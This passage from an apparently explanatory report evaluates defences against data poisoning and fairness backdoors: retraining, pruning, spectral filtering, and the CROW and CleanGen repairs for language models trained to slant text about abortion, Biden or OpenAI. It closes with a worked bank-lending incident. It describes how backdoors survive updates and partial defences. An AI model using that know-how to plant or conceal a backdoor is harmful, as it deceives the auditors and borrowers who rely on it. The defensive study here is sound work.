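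Retraining on corrected data deals with poisoned records more directly, but it costs more and works only if the tester finds most of the poison. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, tracing missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs, but these had contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random. Where possible, correcting false labels is better than deleting records, because filters can remove many genuine records of small groups.

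Further training on clean data takes less computing but is less dependable. The backdoor that Luo and Shu designed to survive updates still produced a wide gap after two more rounds of training, although it is unclear whether those rounds used clean data. When they also mixed in stored examples from earlier rounds, a common way to stop a model forgetting, the gap with the trigger present reached 71.3 points. They conclude that methods that preserve useful knowledge can also preserve a backdoor. Poisoned examples among the stored ones would be a simpler explanation, but Luo and Shu don't say whether there were any.

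### Pruning and filtering

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to do little on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Luo and Shu removed 30% of the model this way. At the last stage, the triggered gap fell from 14.6 to 5.7 points, and the attack success rate in the target group fell from 94.8% to 76.6%.

If the trigger still produced the attacker's answer for about three-quarters of women's images, a gap of only 5.7 points suggests the model was also making many mistakes on men's images. After pruning, a tester should therefore check worst-group accuracy as well as the gap.

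Another defence, spectral filtering, removes training records whose internal representations look unusual. It lowered the attack success rate at the first stage from 63.7% to 57.7%, but the rate was 89.6% by the last stage. The triggered gap grew from 7.7 to 16.1 points across the stages, ending slightly above the 14.6 points without a defence.

Luo and Shu explain that their attack spreads the discrimination through the model's middle layers, so removing individual units or unusual records only partly weakens it. They don't name the model or dataset behind these figures, and the gap without defenses is about half the 30 points in their main test. They write that a typical fairness audit would flag the remaining 5.7 points, but an audit would detect them only if its inputs contained the trigger.

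### Repairing biased language models

Das and colleagues tried two other repairs on models they had trained to write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its activations change more steadily from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a trusted second model beside the suspect one, which it leaves unchanged. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the word the trusted model predicts.

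The table shows average negativity on a scale from 0 to 1, then accuracy on a general knowledge test. The clean model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% for accuracy.

| Attack | No repair | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37, 46% | 0.39, 40% | 0.14, 46% |
| Virtual prompt injection, with a normal answer before each slanted one | 0.48, 46% | 0.44, 33% | 0.13, 46% |
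| Training to prefer slanted answers | 0.29, 36% | 0.16, 29% | 0.13, 46% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers | 0.21, 43% | 0.12, 32% | 0.14, 47% |
| Word trigger (EmbedX) | 0.22, 43% | 0.19, 38% | 0.13, 45% |

CROW removed most of the bias from the weaker topic-based attacks but barely changed the bias from the strongest, and it always reduced general knowledge. Its effect also varied by topic. In the attack in the second row, with 5% of the training data poisoned, negativity about abortion fell from 0.52 to 0.15. With all the data poisoned, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

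CROW sometimes overcorrected when the planted bias was positive. One word-triggered attack had lowered average negativity to 0.11–0.12, and CROW raised it to 0.14–0.15, slightly above the clean model's score. The difference is small, but it is a reason to test repaired models for bias in both directions.

CleanGen brought negativity close to the clean model's level in every case and preserved general knowledge. It requires two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead. The test also favored CleanGen, because the trusted model was the clean original of the one under attack, and a bank with such a copy could use it instead.

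CleanGen would be more useful if the suspect model had learned a valuable skill that the trusted model lacked, but replacing the suspect model's words might remove some of that skill. Das and colleagues did not test this. The trusted model's ordinary bias would also remain. The results also do not establish how well either method would repair discrimination between people.

### A worked incident

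A bank replaces version 7 of its lending model with version 8. Three days later, a routine test runs both versions on the same 2,000 applications, half from men and half from women. Both approve 58% of the men, but women's approvals have fallen from 55% to 46%. Version 8 refuses 110 women whom version 7 approved, and approves 20 whom version 7 refused. Among men, it refuses 30 whom version 7 approved and approves 30 whom version 7 refused. The gap between men's and women's approval rates has widened by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 12.

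The tester first contains the harm. The bank checks version 7's signature and puts that version back into service. The bank also saves version 8 with its training data and logs, stops accepting new training records, and lists everyone version 8 refused so that staff can review those decisions.

The tester then compares the two versions more closely and finds that 78 of the 90 approvals women lost overall were among the 200 self-employed women in the test. Decisions about self-employed men hardly changed. Version 8's signature is valid and the training code is unchanged, but the log shows that the update added 6,000 records from three loan brokers. The new data is therefore the most likely source of the change.

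A tracing program starts from several self-employed women whom version 8 wrongly refused and flags 480 training records, 450 of them from one broker. The bank retrains the model five times without that broker's 2,000 records, and the gap averages 4 points across the five models. When the bank instead removes 2,000 other records with the same mix of sex and employment, the gap stays at about 11 points. Staff check 100 of the broker's flagged records against the original loan documents and find that 86 of the borrowers recorded as defaulting had repaid.

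The labels are false, but the bank doesn't yet know why. The broker blames a conversion program. A fault in that program would not easily explain why the errors affected self-employed women and not self-employed men, so the tester reports that deliberate alteration is likely but unproven. The bank asks for the broker's change logs and accepts no more data from the broker in the meantime.

To repair the model, staff correct the broker's records using the loan documents, because deleting all those records would leave too few self-employed women in the file. The bank then retrains the model as version 9, signs it, and offers loans to the women whom version 8 wrongly refused.

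Finally, the tester compares versions 7 and 9 on 2,000 new applications, because the repair relied partly on the old ones. The gap is 3 points with version 7 and 3.5 with version 9, and approvals of self-employed women differ by less than 2 points between the two versions. The tester repeats the comparison for other groups and with suspected triggers, in case the false records also created a backdoor. Version 9 goes into service with weekly checks by group, and the fairness team starts work on the 3-point gap that existed before the update.
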